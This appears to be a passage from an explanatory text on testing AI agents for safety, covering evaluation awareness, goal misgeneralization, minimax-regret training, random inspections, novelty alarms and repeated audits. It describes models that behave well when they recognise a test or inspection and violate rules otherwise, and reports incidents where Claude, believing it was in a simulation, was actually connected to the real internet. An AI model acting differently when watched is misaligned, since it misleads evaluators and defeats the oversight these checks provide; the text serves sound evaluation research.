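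If a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, the measured rate of violations is too low. Suppose it recognizes 80% of tests and never commits a violation in those, but commits one in 5% of the rest. The measured rate is 1%, while the expected rate in real use is 5%. A clean record is also weaker evidence, because only about 60 of 299 clean runs would be informative, which raises the upper bound on the violation rate from 1% to about 4.9%. The tester couldn't be confident in this calculation, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not have considered, while working, whether it was being tested.

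Awareness can also raise the rate. A model that believes nobody in an exercise is real may take actions it would otherwise refuse. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. If a model is careless in simulations, tests would overstate the risk in ordinary use, but a false cue like this one could lead to real harm. To find out whether awareness raises or lowers a model's rate, testers have to vary the cue and keep the rest of the task the same, as Järviniemi and colleagues did when they added evidence that the maintainer was real.

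### What the remedies leave open

Designers can train the agent in varied environments. If the bridge over the lava had moved around in training, a new position would have been an ordinary case. But variety helps only with the features the designers thought to vary, and rare cases may have too little influence on what the agent learns. Suppose the door is open on one training run in a thousand and H carries a penalty of 5. An agent that enters H every time loses 0.2961 on those runs compared with the long route, but only about 0.0003 averaged over all runs. Training that stops slightly short of the optimum could easily leave that habit in place.

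*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a remedy for this. Regret is the gap between the best possible return in an environment and the return the agent gets. When training minimizes the largest expected regret, the open door's regret of 0.2961 counts in full, however rare the open door is. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when an agent approximately maximizes its average return, but not when it approximately minimizes the largest expected regret. In grid experiments, training on randomly varied environments still led to goal misgeneralization. Regret-based methods resisted it better, although they did not always find the policy the theory calls for. They also can't give weight to an environment the training system can't generate.

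Splitting visit rates by condition would reveal an agent that crosses only when unwatched, but only if the engineer recorded that condition. Each split also leaves less data in each group. Five yes-or-no conditions make 32 combinations, and bounding the violation rate at 1% in every one requires 9,568 clean exposures in total. If the condition is whether the model believes it is in a test, the engineer may not be able to observe it.

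If the supervisor's presence is known, Leike and colleagues suggest penalizing the agent when its actions depend on whether the supervisor is there. An agent that always cuts through the punishment cell would also avoid this penalty, so the punishment still has to work. They also suggest inspecting at random times. In the running example, with a penalty of 5 that applies only during inspections, a return-maximizing agent avoids H if somebody inspects more than about 34% of runs. This works only if the agent can't tell which runs are inspected. Older models could not reliably distinguish UK AISI's simulated workplace for coding agents from real use, although two of them could tell evaluation scenarios from deployment when prompted.

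An alarm for unfamiliar states could stop the closed-door agent at F the first time it sees the door open. The alarm would not go off in a familiar state that has become dangerous, such as B2 after the hazard moves there unseen. It also needs a safe response, since stopping does not help a car on a motorway or a patient whose glucose is falling. False alarms on 1% of steps would interrupt about 63% of 100-step runs, and operators may start to ignore the alarm.

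Repeated audits can catch changes after release, such as a new environment or further training. After such a change, the engineer should restart the count of clean exposures, because the earlier ones came from a different environment or policy. An audit can't prevent violations that happen before it, and repeated audits give an agent more chances to pass by luck. An agent whose violation rate is just above 1% has about a 5% chance of passing a test of 299 exposures. Over 20 audits, it has a 64% chance of passing at least once, so one pass shouldn't cancel earlier failures unless someone has changed the agent. If the agent recognizes audits and behaves differently during them, more of the same audits will give the same misleading result.
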